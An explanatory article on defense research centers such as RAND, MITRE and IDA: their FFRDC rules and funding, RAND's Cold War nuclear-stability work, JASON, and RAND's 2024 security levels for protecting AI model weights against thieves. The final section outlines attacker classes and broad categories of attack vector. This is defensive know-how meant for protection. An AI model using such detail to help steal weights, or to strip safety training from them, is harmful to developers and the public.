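# Defense research centers such as RAND, MITRE and IDA as intermediaries for AI safety ideas

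## What are defense research centers, and how do they reach security agencies?

Defense research centers are private organizations, usually nonprofits, that do studies and engineering work for a government's military, intelligence and homeland security agencies under long-term contracts. Three of the best known in the United States are RAND, which began in 1946 as an Army Air Forces research project; MITRE, an engineering organization in McLean, Virginia; and the Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA) in Alexandria, Virginia. Each operates several federally funded research and development centers (FFRDCs), a legal category with its own rules on access, independence and competition.

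In recent years these organizations have also taken up concerns about advanced AI that began among AI laboratories and safety researchers, and have adopted some of the same vocabulary. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, and they are worth stealing because anyone who copies them can run the model. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds humans across a wide range of tasks, though definitions vary. Loss of control means that an AI system acts against its operators' intentions and they cannot reliably stop or correct it. Much of the money for research on these subjects comes from safety philanthropy, meaning foundations and donors who want to reduce catastrophic risks from AI. The largest is Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025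 and is funded mainly by Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna.

A center like RAND could bring AI safety concerns to officials who would not otherwise hear them, because a Pentagon office that has never dealt with an AI safety group may well have worked with RAND for decades. But that long relationship is based on RAND's FFRDC contracts, and most of its research on frontier AI is done outside them.

### The rules for an FFRDC

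The rules for FFRDCs are in the *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers* section of Part 35 of the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the US government's purchasing rulebook. Under these rules, an FFRDC exists to meet a special long-term research need that neither the agency's own staff nor ordinary contractors can meet as effectively. To do that work, the center gets more access than an ordinary contractor to government and supplier data, including sensitive and proprietary data, and to government employees and facilities.

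Most of the restrictions follow from that access. Seeing companies' proprietary data would give an FFRDC an advantage in bidding against them, so it may not use what it sees to compete with the private sector. It must also operate "in the public interest with objectivity and independence", stay free of organizational conflicts of interest, and disclose its affairs fully to its sponsor, the agency that funds the center and is responsible for its use.

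The sponsor and the center set out their relationship in a written agreement. The Federal Acquisition Regulation's *Sponsoring agreements* section requires it to state at least the center's purpose and mission, what happens to its assets if the relationship ends, what it may do with retained earnings, and whether it may accept work from anyone other than the sponsor. The agreement must also bar the center from competing with non-FFRDC organizations for federal work, except for contracts to run an FFRDC. It lasts at most five years. After a review, the sponsor can renew it for up to five years at a time.

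The ban on competing need not extend to the parent organization's other operations, an exception that matters a great deal for AI research. RAND as a whole can therefore take grants, accept gifts and bid for contracts, while its FFRDCs work under the stricter rules.

Since February 1, 2026, defense contracting officers have used a rewritten Part 35 of the Federal Acquisition Regulation, under the Department of War's *Class Deviation—Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 35*. (The Department of Defense now uses "Department of War" as a second name.) The new version, *FAR Overhaul* Part 35, renumbers the sections and uses plainer words, but it keeps the access, the duties and the exception for parent organizations. It also keeps the review before renewal, in which the sponsor assesses, among other things, whether the center has stayed objective. This is slightly odd,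 since the sponsor is also the client whose programs the center studies.

Sponsors have even more control over defense centers. The primary sponsor must approve all of a defense FFRDC's work before it goes on contract, according to Gallo's (2026) overview for the Congressional Research Service, *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers (FFRDCs)*. Congress also caps the staff-years that these centers can spend on work for the Defense Department, and every year since 1993 it has barred the department from setting up new ones. Defense officials told the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, that demand for the centers is well above the cap, which pushes some work into later years. A new subject such as loss of control would have to compete for those staff-years with missile programs and personnel policy, and an official would have to want the work enough to fund it.

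Outside checks on the system have had mixed results. In 2019, Gallo reports, auditors found that all five of the department's study and analysis centers had conflict-of-interest policies that followed the rules. In 2022 they found that the Pentagon office in charge of the FFRDC program did not receive yearly information on how well the centers performed. Contractors' associations complain that private firms can now do much of this work and that the centers drift into fields outside their original mission.

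### Which centers RAND, MITRE and IDA run

The United States has 41 federally funded research and development centers (FFRDCs). They spent $31.8 billion on research and development in fiscal year 2025, according to the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics' *R&D Spending at Federally Funded R&D Centers Holds Steady in FY 2025*. Most are laboratories, such as Los Alamos. RAND, MITRE and IDA run thirteen of the 41. The same agency's *Master Government List of Federally Funded R&D Centers* (2026) lists the centers and their sponsors as of February 2026.

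| Operator | FFRDC | Sponsor |
|---|---|---|
| RAND | Project AIR FORCE | Department of the Air Force |
| RAND | Arroyo Center | Department of the Army |
| RAND | National Defense Research Institute | Under Secretary of Defense for Acquisition and Sustainment |
| RAND | Homeland Security Operational Analysis Center | Department of Homeland Security |
| MITRE | National Security Engineering Center | Under Secretary of Defense for Research and Engineering |
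| MITRE | Homeland Security Systems Engineering and Development Institute | Department of Homeland Security |
| MITRE | National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence | National Institute of Standards and Technology |
| MITRE | Center for Advanced Aviation System Development | Federal Aviation Administration |
| MITRE | Center for Enterprise Modernization | Internal Revenue Service, with Veterans Affairs, Social Security and Commerce |
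| MITRE | CMS Alliance to Modernize Healthcare | Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services |
| IDA | Systems and Analyses Center | Under Secretary of Defense for Acquisition and Sustainment |
| IDA | Center for Communications and Computing | National Security Agency |
| IDA | Science and Technology Policy Institute | National Science Foundation |

The term "defense research center" fits RAND's four centers best, since all of them serve the military or homeland security. RAND describes their output as studies and analysis only; they don't build systems or run laboratories. The National Defense Research Institute has the widest reach. According to RAND's *About NSRD*, its sponsors also include the Joint Staff, the combatant commands and the defense intelligence community. The term fits MITRE less well, because four of its six centers serve civilian agencies, including one that works on cybersecurity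 with the federal standards institute. IDA's center for the National Security Agency is primarily a research laboratory, so the defense rules let it respond to some research solicitations that other FFRDCs may not answer.

An operator can also lose a center. RAND ran the Science and Technology Policy Institute until December 2003, when IDA replaced it.

### Who asks for the work, and who pays

An FFRDC study begins with a sponsor's question. Other research at the same organization can begin with a foundation's offer of a grant for a particular project, or with staff choosing a subject and paying for the work from the organization's gifts and reserves. RAND says that requests from clients and grantmakers largely drive its topics, and that it uses gifts and its endowment for projects "too new or too urgent to attract traditional client support".

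Most of RAND's income still comes from government clients. RAND's *How We're Funded* gives revenue of $469.7 million for fiscal year 2025, excluding subcontracts and RAND-initiated research. The Pentagon, the armed services and other national security agencies supplied about $185 million of this, and the Department of Homeland Security another $58 million, so a little over half came from security agencies. Contributions and foundation money came to about $91 million, just under a fifth. RAND groups this revenue by funder rather than by subject, and the contributions and foundation money cover health and education as well as AI.

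RAND's two main centers on AI belong to a division called Global and Emerging Risks, which is not an FFRDC. The Center on AI, Security, and Technology (CAST), led by Sella Nevo, grew out of two earlier centers, the Technology and Security Policy Center and the Meselson Center. Its researchers study the computing power that frontier AI systems need, how to protect those systems, and the overlap of AI and biology, where the worry is that a model could help someone make a pathogen. CAST also runs Canary, a joint initiative with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates what AI models can do. The Center for the Geopolitics of AGI, led by Joel Predd, works on strategy and runs crisis games.

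RAND says that much of CAST's research is "independently initiated and supported by donors". RAND's *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI* describes the entire center as independently initiated and funded by "income from operations" and philanthropic gifts. RAND lists Coefficient Giving, Good Ventures (the foundation of Moskovitz and Tuna), the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, Longview and Founders Pledge among the division's supporters. All are regularly involved in AI safety philanthropy.

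When newspapers or officials use "RAND's AI work" to mean its reports on frontier AI risk, they are mostly referring to work done outside RAND's FFRDC contracts. No military sponsor requested that work or approved it in advance, and the cap on staff-years does not apply to it.

The line between donor-funded and government-funded work is less clear than this suggests. "Much of" leaves room for sponsored projects at CAST, and the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office is among RAND's paying clients. "Income from operations" presumably means what RAND has left over from its other contracts, so government work would indirectly help fund the study of AGI. CAST also draws on researchers from throughout RAND, so the same person could plausibly write for the Air Force one month and for a donor-funded project the next, and officials would see the same name on the cover of both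 reports.

RAND lists unrestricted gifts separately from directed ones. Money that Coefficient Giving recommended appears among the unrestricted gifts for 2025, while Tallinn's appears among the directed ones. In 2023 Open Philanthropy gave RAND money to spend at the discretion of its president, Jason Matheny, who used it to start a technology policy training program and a research fund on emerging technology and security. Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives (2025)* (2025) records a similar gift, which Matheny divided among the training program, the research fund, RAND's graduate school and a new center for China studies.

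RAND states that donors have no influence over its findings or recommendations. Even if this is true, the statement does not cover which questions RAND studies. A funder who gives because RAND will study AI risk has some influence over that choice. The Air Force has much more, since it sets the question and approves the project.

Several other organizations come up in the same discussions but are not FFRDCs. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) is a policy research center at Georgetown University. The Royal United Services Institute (RUSI) is a long-established defense and security institute in London, and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, also in London, is a much younger think tank that works on extreme risks. These three have no sponsoring agreement to give them privileged access to US agency data, but they also face no ban on competing and need no sponsor's approval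 for their projects. Their standing with officials depends on the quality of their work and whom they know. RAND's donor-funded centers are formally in much the same position, except that they share a name, a building and colleagues with four FFRDCs.

### How ideas reach officials

A commissioned study is the most direct channel, because the agency that requests and pays for it will presumably read it. In December 2025, according to the procurement data site HigherGov, Air Combat Command ordered a one-year study from RAND's Project AIR FORCE on reducing the risks of replacing the Minuteman missile with the Sentinel. The order was worth up to $1 million and was awarded without competition.

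Congress can also commission work. In the 2000s it allowed the Air Force to buy 60 F-22 fighters under a multiyear contract, but required an independent cost analysis from an FFRDC other than IDA, because a possible conflict of interest had tainted IDA's earlier review. RAND, which runs the Air Force's own studies center, did the analysis. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that RAND expected savings of about $411 million, compared with the Air Force's estimate of $225 million. The case shows how much Congress values these centers' independence, and that FFRDC status does not guarantee it.

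No agency is waiting for a donor-funded report on AI, so the research center has to find readers for it. Publishing is easy, since most RAND research is free online, but briefings do more to reach decision-makers. RAND has a congressional relations team that staff members can call. It also makes the findings of its classified research available to decision-makers, which few AI safety groups could do.

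Congressional testimony puts an argument on the public record, along with some information about who funds the witness's employer. In a disclosure for a House hearing, RAND (2022) listed its master contracts for the four FFRDCs and referred readers to its annual reports for the names of donors. Research centers also reach officials through crisis games. RAND says its AGI center has run hundreds of them for policymakers, industry leaders, academics and foreign partners. Officials in these games spend some hours working through a scenario they might never have read a report about.

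Ideas also reach agencies through people who move between research centers and government. Under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, federal agencies can borrow staff from FFRDCs, universities and some nonprofits for up to two years at a time. A borrowed researcher works on the agency's problems from the inside and brings existing views about AI. Career moves have the same effect over a longer period. Matheny worked at IARPA, the intelligence agencies' research funder, then at CSET and in the White House before he came to RAND. Matan Chorev, who heads Global and Emerging Risks at RAND, was most recently the second-ranking official on the State Department's policy planning staff, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *AI, China, and the New Risks to U.S. Security*. Both men presumably brought from government a sense of which offices make which decisions and which arguments persuade the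 officials there. Analysts who move the other way, into government office, can act on their ideas without an intermediary.

Drafting help is the hardest channel to observe. An official writing an order or a bill asks an outside expert for a definition, a numerical threshold or a paragraph of text, and the finished document doesn't show who supplied it. RAND's part in President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI is the disputed example. RAND says it does not advocate for specific policies, yet CAST's stated research areas include "developing and critiquing specific legal and policy options". Offering an option is different from advocating it, but the difference shrinks when the official asking has a deadline and only one option to consider.

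## What did RAND's Cold War analysts do for nuclear stability and arms control?

RAND's standing with security officials owes much to its work on nuclear weapons in the 1950s. Its analysts had a part in three developments often credited to them: American bombers that were harder to destroy on the ground, locks on nuclear weapons, and the idea that enemies can cooperate to keep a crisis from becoming a war. The Air Force, the weapons laboratories, Congress and the Soviet government also contributed, and RAND's share varies a lot from case to case.

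### Bombers that could survive an attack

In the early 1950s the Strategic Air Command, which flew America's nuclear bombers, kept most of them in the United States in peacetime. It planned to move the medium bombers to overseas bases once a war began. The bases were close to Soviet targets, which saved fuel, but also within easy reach of Soviet bombers.

RAND began studying the problem because its client, the Air Force, asked it to. According to a later RAND report on the project, Air Force headquarters posed the questions in 1951, and in 1952 General Hoyt Vandenberg, the chief of staff, asked RAND to work faster. The team, led by Albert Wohlstetter, finished the first phase in 1953 and presented its findings widely at headquarters and in the commands.

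*Selection and Use of Strategic Air Bases* (Wohlstetter, Hoffman and colleagues, 1954) compared four arrangements for a force of about 1,600 B-47 medium bombers and their reconnaissance versions. The bombers could operate from bases near the Soviet Union, from overseas bases farther back, from the United States with refueling in the air, or from the United States with landings overseas only to refuel. For each arrangement, the team estimated the costs of reaching the targets and of supply, and the losses to Soviet fighters and on the ground.

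Bombers fighting from overseas bases would be vulnerable to attack. Five-sixths of the planned bases lay within 100 miles of the sea, and most would get too little warning to evacuate. Refueling in the air avoided those bases, but destroying 80 percent of a set of Soviet industrial targets that way would cost 3.2 times as much as refueling on the ground. The team therefore preferred ground refueling stops, which would leave only a small part of the force on exposed bases at any moment.

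The home bases were vulnerable too. The team estimated that a surprise Soviet attack with 120 atomic bombs could destroy 75 to 85 percent of the medium bombers in the United States, but that adequate warning would keep losses below 20 percent. Wohlstetter and colleagues proposed that radar data should trigger an evacuation automatically, and that the evacuation plan should be separate from the attack plan. A false alarm could then empty the bases without also sending bombers to attack the Soviet Union.

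The Air Force did move in this direction, but it is hard to say how much RAND influenced it. Wohlstetter and colleagues wrote that the existing program was already "moving even closer to the preferred system", and that some medium-bomber units had adopted refueling bases. The dates are consistent with the Air Force making these changes on its own, but also with the briefings having persuaded it before the report came out in April 1954.

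The more lasting idea was to judge a nuclear force by what would survive an enemy attack. A large force that can be destroyed on the ground may deter less than a smaller one that can ride out the attack and hit back, which strategists call having a second-strike capability. RAND's recent *AGI Rideout* paper borrows this idea.

Missiles soon made the bombers harder to protect. Wohlstetter and Hoffman (1954), in *Defending a Strategic Force After 1960*, warned that the defenses planned for the bombers would be useless against intercontinental missiles, which would arrive with almost no warning. The United States eventually responded by putting its own missiles in buried silos and on submarines. The submarines were the Navy's project, and the Navy had not commissioned RAND's basing work.

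Before he joined RAND in 1982, Glenn Kent worked in the Pentagon as an Air Force general. He found that limiting the damage from a Soviet attack would cost more than it would cost the Soviets to launch a bigger one. According to Kent's *Thinking About America's Defense*, this finding shifted policy toward a secure second strike.

Wohlstetter's research exposed a weakness in the Air Force's plans, but the Air Force, his client, could also use it to defend its budget. His article *The Delicate Balance of Terror* explained to a wider public how hard deterrence was to maintain. When *Air Force Magazine* ran it, the editors introduced it as an answer to people who wanted to divert money from the strategic strike force.

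### Locks on nuclear weapons

In October 1958 Fred Iklé, a sociologist at RAND, and two colleagues examined another risk, that a nuclear weapon might go off by accident or because one person with access to it decided to use it. Iklé later recalled, in a passage quoted in the blog post *Nuclear Explosion*, that American weapons had no safety locks until 1957 and that a single airman could sometimes have set one off. *On the Risk of an Accidental or Unauthorized Nuclear Detonation* (Iklé 1958) proposed locks on the weapons themselves and more use of environmental sensors, which keep a warhead from arming until they detect the conditions of a real delivery, such as the acceleration of a missile launch.

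American weapons did get coded locks, known as permissive action links. An obituary of Albert Madansky, one of Iklé's co-authors, on the website of the Tifereth Israel synagogue traces them to the RAND report. *The Origins and Evolution of S2C at Sandia National Laboratories* (Stevens 2001), the engineers' own history, suggests a smaller role for RAND. It dates an Atomic Weapon Safety Board to 1957, an Air Force safety study group to 1957–58, and sensors for warheads to 1958, the year of Iklé's memorandum. Work on the coded links followed between 1960 and 1962. The sensors would probably have come without RAND, but RAND has a better claim to have argued early for the locks.

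The push for locks came largely from worries about allies. In late 1960, members of Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy toured NATO bases in Europe and saw allied pilots sitting in aircraft loaded with American nuclear weapons. A single American sentry stood on the runway to stop an unauthorized takeoff. The committee asked whether the United States had legally "lost possession" of these weapons, according to a document collection reprinted by OpEdNews.

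In January 1961 a B-52 carrying two hydrogen bombs broke up near Goldsboro, North Carolina. According to the National Security Archive, a group that publishes declassified documents, Sandia's engineers later concluded that one switch in the "safe" position had prevented a catastrophe. President Kennedy and his adviser McGeorge Bundy stopped sending weapons to NATO allies until plans for locks on them were under way.

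Kennedy's science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, then set out the choices in a memorandum attached to the White House's *Permissive Links for Nuclear Weapons in NATO* (1962). He listed four possible purposes for a lock:

- to stop a single psychotic individual
- to meet the legal requirements of American control
- to stop American or allied troops from firing without authority in a crisis
- to make a stolen weapon useless

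Wiesner thought the first had already been met, at least in part, and that the last needed more research. Locking only the Jupiter missiles in Turkey and Italy and the bombs for allied aircraft on alert would cost $2.9 million. Locking every nuclear weapon sent to NATO forces in Europe, including American forces, would cost $23.4 million. On June 6, 1962, Kennedy chose the full program.

Wiesner considered Iklé's main concern partly solved. Neither Wiesner nor Kennedy mentioned RAND in these papers, but that proves little, since officials seldom say where they first met an idea. The hardware came from the weapons laboratories. According to Sandia National Laboratories, the Atomic Energy Commission had asked for a lock on the Jupiter warhead in April 1962, six weeks before Kennedy's order.

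The Joint Chiefs of Staff had argued that no single device could increase both safety and readiness, and they cared more about readiness. Kennedy's government gave the NATO locks the highest national priority in March 1963, but that August it put off a decision on locks for the Minuteman missiles based in the United States, as the Department of Defense's *Permissive link for Minuteman* (1963) records. When Minuteman later got unlock codes, crews set them to eight zeros, so the locks gave little protection against the lone airman Iklé had worried about. Princeton Alumni Weekly credits Bruce Blair, a scholar of nuclear command, with helping to persuade the Air Force to change the codes.

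### How protected forces make a crisis safer

The economist Thomas Schelling worked out why vulnerable weapons are dangerous even when nobody wants a war. In his 1958 RAND paper *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, he asked whether two rational players could reason their way into attacking because each feared that the other would attack out of fear.

Take two countries, each of which can wait or strike. The numbers below are invented, and show what one country loses in each outcome.

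| Outcome for this country | Both forces vulnerable | Both forces protected |
|---|---:|---:|
| Neither side strikes | 0 | −90 × 0 = 0 |
| It strikes and the other waits | −20 | −90 |
| Both strike at once | −60 | −90 |
| It waits and the other strikes | −100 | −90 |

When forces are vulnerable, peace is still the best outcome. But a country that strikes first destroys most of the other's weapons and suffers only weak retaliation, while a country that waits too long loses almost everything. Let *p* be the chance that the other side is about to strike. The average loss is 100*p* from waiting and 20 + 40*p* from striking, so striking is better whenever *p* is above one-third.

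Each government also knows that the other is doing this calculation. A false radar alarm in one country can raise its estimate of *p* and lead it to prepare for war. Its rival sees this, raises its own estimate and prepares too, which makes the first country more afraid. Both estimates can end up above one-third even though neither government wanted to attack.

If both forces can survive an attack, each side loses 90 in a war, whoever starts it. Striking makes that loss certain, while waiting leads to it only if the other side attacks, so waiting is better unless an attack is certain. A government can therefore wait to check whether an alarm is real. This situation, in which neither side gains by shooting first, is called crisis stability. It depends on leaders who calculate in roughly this way and whose orders are obeyed, which is why Iklé's locks also matter.

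The same reasoning changed what arms control was for. In Schelling (1980), *The Strategy of Conflict*, a later edition of his 1960 book, he asked how many missiles a treaty should allow. Suppose a country needs 100 missiles left after an attack, and each attacking missile has an even chance of destroying one target. If the country has 200, an attacker must fire about 200 to bring it down to 100. If it has 400, the attacker needs 800, and if it has 800, the attacker needs 2,400. With equal numbers on both sides, a higher limit can thus be safer than a lower one. (In the 1970s both countries put several warheads on each missile, which undid much of this arithmetic, since one missile could then threaten several others.)

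Many disarmers wanted fewer weapons, but Schelling's reasoning sometimes called for more, which made it easier for soldiers to accept. In his 1960 essay *Reciprocal measures for arms stabilization*, he pointed out that schemes against surprise attack were compatible with a national military policy and might eventually win the support of the armed services. Arms control expressed in military language kept the idea of cooperating with an enemy but mostly dropped the goal of getting rid of nuclear weapons.

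RAND gave Schelling some of the ideas and people behind *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961), but the book was not a RAND project. His 1958 paper was RAND work, and Wohlstetter and Rowen thanked him along with much of RAND's strategy staff in *Objectives of the United States Military Posture* (1959). By December 1960, however, he was a Harvard professor, and he wrote the book with Morton Halperin, also at Harvard. It grew out of a summer study run by the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, and the Twentieth Century Fund published it. Schelling and Halperin wanted arms control to make war less likely, limit the damage if it came, and reduce the cost of preparing for it.

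These ideas only sometimes led to agreements. Wohlstetter advised the American delegation at the 1958 Geneva conference on surprise attack, which ended without a deal. Schelling later chaired a government committee on accidental war that favored a direct communications line to Moscow. Jess Gorkin, the editor of *Parade* magazine, had also campaigned for one. The two governments set up the line in 1963, after seeing how slowly their messages traveled during the Cuban missile crisis.

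### Did the experts convert both superpowers?

The best-known argument that RAND's analysts helped nuclear stability and arms control comes from the political scientist Emanuel Adler. Adler (1992), in *The Emergence of Cooperation*, calls the American arms control thinkers an "epistemic community", a network of experts who share beliefs about how a problem works and what to do about it. Nobody had fought a war with nuclear weapons on both sides, so leaders had little experience to learn from and relied on the experts' theories and models. American politicians took up some of those ideas, which then spread abroad, including to the Soviet Union. Adler describes the experts as several factions with enough in common to stand together against their rivals.

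The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 fits this account well. It strictly limited American and Soviet missile defenses, which made sense only if both governments accepted that defending oneself could be dangerous. A country has more reason to strike first if it can shoot down most of the missiles its weakened enemy fires back. Defense Secretary Robert McNamara put this argument to the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, in 1967. Kosygin rejected it, but the Soviet government signed the treaty five years later. In the years between, American and Soviet scientists discussed missile defense at the private Pugwash conferences, and diplomats discussed it in formal negotiations.

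There are other explanations for the change. Soviet missile defenses were expensive and did not work well, and the American program threatened to pull ahead. By 1972 the Soviet Union had also caught up in intercontinental missiles, so it could accept limits without being left behind. Soviet scientists also had their own doubts about missile defense. The Soviet military went on to build large land-based missiles with several accurate warheads each, suited to attacking American silos. This is the strongest evidence against a full conversion, because a government that had fully adopted crisis stability would have had good reason not to build them.

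American politics also mattered. Public protest over radioactive fallout helped push Eisenhower toward talks on a nuclear test ban, an idea he had not favored at first. Adler's argument allows for politics. In *Las comunidades epistémicas, el orden mundial y la creación de un programa*, the Spanish version of an essay from the same journal issue, Adler and Haas (1992) wrote that cooperation may depend on governments using their power to support the experts' ideas. Still, Adler's thesis is more convincing about the content of the agreements, particularly why they restricted defenses, than about why governments signed when they did.

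Some people concerned about AI have taken Adler's history as a model. *The emergence of cooperation*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, compares the nuclear strategists with the effective altruism movement, many of whose members work on AI risk. A commenter there had already used Adler to draw lessons for military AI. The comparison leaves out how many of the strategists went into government. Henry Rowen, Charles Hitch and Alain Enthoven all left RAND for McNamara's Pentagon. Iklé ran the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency from 1973 to 1977 and later became the Pentagon's policy chief.

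Even insiders sometimes failed to change policy. Iklé publicly argued against launching missiles on warning of an attack, before any warhead had landed. The Minuteman force nevertheless stayed on high alert after the Cold War ended, according to the National Security Archive (2019).

In the early 1960s, Goldstein and Miller raised a more basic objection in their essay *Accidental War*. "There are no experts on Accidental War," they wrote, only people who read newspapers and RAND reports with varying amounts of imagination. This is a fair point about the limits of the evidence, but the strategists could still show which arrangements would make a false alarm more dangerous.

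### The missile gap, counterforce and Vietnam

RAND's concern with vulnerability also contributed to a larger false alarm, over Soviet missiles. In 1954 Wohlstetter and colleagues had admitted that they had "no reliable knowledge" of Soviet forces two years ahead, and they worked through a range of possible attacks. The public debate reflected less of this uncertainty. In 1957 the Gaither committee, an outside panel advising Eisenhower, drew on RAND's work when it warned that Soviet missiles might soon be able to destroy the American bomber force. John F. Kennedy campaigned in 1960 on a "missile gap" in the Soviets' favor. By September 1961 satellite photographs had shown that the Soviets had only a handful of intercontinental missiles and that the United States was well ahead.

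The high forecasts behind the missile gap came from intelligence agencies, above all the Air Force's, not from RAND. RAND vividly described what the Soviets could do with a large missile force, and many readers took this as a sign that the Soviets were about to have one.

RAND analysts also worked on counterforce, which means targeting an enemy's weapons rather than its cities. William Kaufmann argued that the United States should hit Soviet military targets first and hold back enough weapons to threaten Soviet cities, to give Soviet leaders a reason to spare American cities. McNamara heard Kaufmann's briefing in 1961 and announced a version of the policy in June 1962. He soon backed away from it, partly because the Air Force used it to justify buying more missiles.

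There was a humane case for counterforce targeting, which aimed to spare cities. But a force that could destroy Soviet missiles before launch also gave Soviet leaders a reason to fire early, so counterforce conflicted with the crisis stability that Schelling recommended. RAND never offered a single nuclear doctrine, and officials could choose the analyst whose conclusion they preferred.

This had worse consequences in Vietnam. From 1964 RAND interviewed more than 2,000 prisoners, defectors and refugees to find out what kept the Viet Cong fighting. The first researchers, John Donnell and Joseph Zasloff, found that the Viet Cong were disciplined and committed. Leon Gouré, who took over the project, reported that air attacks were breaking their morale, which was welcome news to the Air Force and McNamara's Pentagon. Colleagues at RAND disputed his reading of the interviews, but for a time officials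 listened to him.

In 1971 Daniel Ellsberg, who had worked at RAND, acted on his conscience and gave newspapers the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War that he had copied from RAND's files. The leak badly damaged RAND's relations with the Pentagon, and Rowen, by then RAND's president, lost his job. The leak also put at risk the access to secrets that made RAND useful to officials.

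### JASON, a second model of advice

JASON is a group of a few dozen scientists, originally mostly physicists, who advise the US government on technical questions. Most are university professors with security clearances who gather each summer to work on problems agencies bring them. They choose new members themselves and can turn down a study. JASON members find it easier than RAND analysts to give unwelcome answers, because a tenured physicist's salary doesn't depend on clients as a RAND analyst's does.

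JASON needs another organization to handle its contracts and clearances. IDA did this from the group's founding in 1960, the Stanford Research Institute (SRI) took over in 1973, and MITRE followed in 1981. JASON kept its members and methods through both changes. Tenure protects the members, but the group still depends on outside funding for its studies. When the Pentagon moved to end its contract in 2019, the National Nuclear Security Administration, which looks after the nuclear stockpile, stepped in to keep the group going.

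JASON's record is as mixed as RAND's. In 1966 its members told McNamara that bombing North Vietnam had not measurably reduced the North's support for the war in the South. They also proposed a barrier of electronic sensors to detect troops and trucks moving south. McNamara built a version of it, which the military used to direct more bombing. Protesters later singled out JASON members on their campuses.

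The group had a better result in 1995, when it concluded that the United States could maintain its nuclear weapons without test explosions. President Clinton cited that work when he backed a complete test ban. The Senate rejected the treaty in 1999, but the United States has kept to a moratorium on test explosions since 1992.

JASON has also advised the Pentagon on AI. In 2017 its members described AGI as a small area of AI research and called claims of an existential threat from AI "at best uninformed".

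## How did RAND turn the fear of stolen AI models into security levels?

Frontier AI models are expensive to train but cheap to run. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Generating about 750 words with a finished model cost less than half a cent. Someone who steals the weights gets the product of that spending, and then needs only computers to run the model and knowledge of its architecture, which they may be able to work out from the weights.

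Laboratories had an obvious commercial reason to worry about model theft, and safety researchers had other reasons. A developer that serves its model over the internet can watch for misuse, turn away customers and train the model to refuse dangerous requests. In *Security*, a talk on protecting data centers and weights, Thiergart (2025) pointed out that a thief can remove the safety training, and that the developer then has no control over who uses the model or for what. A forum post, *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, adds that theft could undermine work on alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend. Presumably the fear is that a careful developer's precautions do little good once a careless one is running the same model.

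By RAND's count, at least one and arguably two of the most capable models of their time had already leaked permanently. In late 2023 Anthropic and OpenAI published policies that promised stronger safeguards, including security, as their models became more dangerous. But these policies did not yet include concrete security plans, and outsiders had no agreed way to ask how secure a laboratory was or should be.

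RAND published an interim report in 2023 and the final version in May 2024. Sella Nevo was the lead author, and RAND's president, Jason Matheny, co-wrote the interim report. Donors funded the work. People from both AI and government helped shape the vocabulary before either group had to use it. The team interviewed 32 people, including 14 senior staff from frontier AI companies and six government specialists in information security. The acknowledgments thank Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, and Anne Neuberger, then a White House official responsible for cybersecurity.

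### Attackers, attacks and protections

Whether a system is secure depends on who is attacking it, so RAND first sorted hacking and spying operations into five classes of operational capacity (OC), based on their people, time, money and existing access. It then defined five security levels (SL), each by the class of attacker that a system at that level should stop.

| Level | What a system at this level should do | Attacker class | Size of the operation | Typical attackers |
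|---|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Likely stop amateur attempts | OC1 | One person with limited expertise, several days, up to $1,000 | Hobbyist hackers |
| SL2 | Likely stop most opportunistic attempts by professionals | OC2 | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Individual professional hackers, or skilled groups on low-priority jobs |
| SL3 | Likely stop cybercrime syndicates and insiders | OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an insider with fewer resources but real access | Criminal groups, industrial spies, disgruntled employees |
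| SL4 | Likely stop most standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | OC4 | 100 people with varied skills, a year, up to $10 million, plus state resources | Many foreign intelligence agencies |
| SL5 | Plausibly stop most top-priority operations by the most capable institutions | OC5 | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge, several years, up to $1 billion, plus state access built up over decades | The few operations that the most capable states care about most |

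RAND requires less certainty at SL5 than at SL4. A system at SL4 can "likely" stop most attacks of its class, while at SL5 it is enough that someone could plausibly claim this.

The team then listed 38 attack vectors, or ways for an attacker to get closer to the weights, in nine categories. Four are familiar from ordinary computer security: running unauthorized code, compromising credentials, undermining the access control system and bypassing the security system. The other five are attacks specific to AI, unusual routes to data or networks, physical intrusion, attacks through suppliers, and human intelligence (working through people). RAND generally required evidence that someone had carried out an attack before listing it. It also listed an attack if several experts testified to secret cases, or if most of those who commented thought it was new but likely.

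The experts also scored how feasible each attack would be for each kind of attacker, from 1 (low) to 5 (high). They imagined a single operation against an average technology company with only basic security. RAND showed them draft scores, asked for corrections and held workshops where they could argue with one another. It then published rough averages of their opinions, leaving out any that known cases contradicted.

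An attack counts as feasible if it scores above 1, and this largely determines the security level at which a protection starts. Suppose an attack scores 1 for OC1 through OC3, 2 for OC4 and 4 for OC5 (invented numbers). OC4 is the lowest class that could carry it out, so the defense starts at SL4. Eight of the 38 attacks are like this, infeasible for criminals and insiders but feasible for states.

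RAND used this sorting to create a benchmark for each level, listing the measures it estimates are the minimum needed to stop that class of attacker. Each benchmark includes everything in the levels below it. RAND adjusted the lists through further rounds of consultation, partly to ensure a second defense if the first one failed.

RAND chose fixed levels, although general frameworks, such as the one from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), have moved toward letting each organization define its own security needs. RAND admits that a fixed list can distract a company from its particular weaknesses. But it argues that the public has a stake in the security of these models, and that without common levels two companies could mean very different things by "robust security."

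### A worked example

A developer might expect a foreign intelligence service to try to steal its model. Many such services fall within OC4, which the table matches with SL4. RAND advises readers to go by the full definition of a class rather than its title, so the developer should also estimate the size of the operation. An operation with a hundred people working for a year on a budget of $10 million would confirm that SL4 is the right level.

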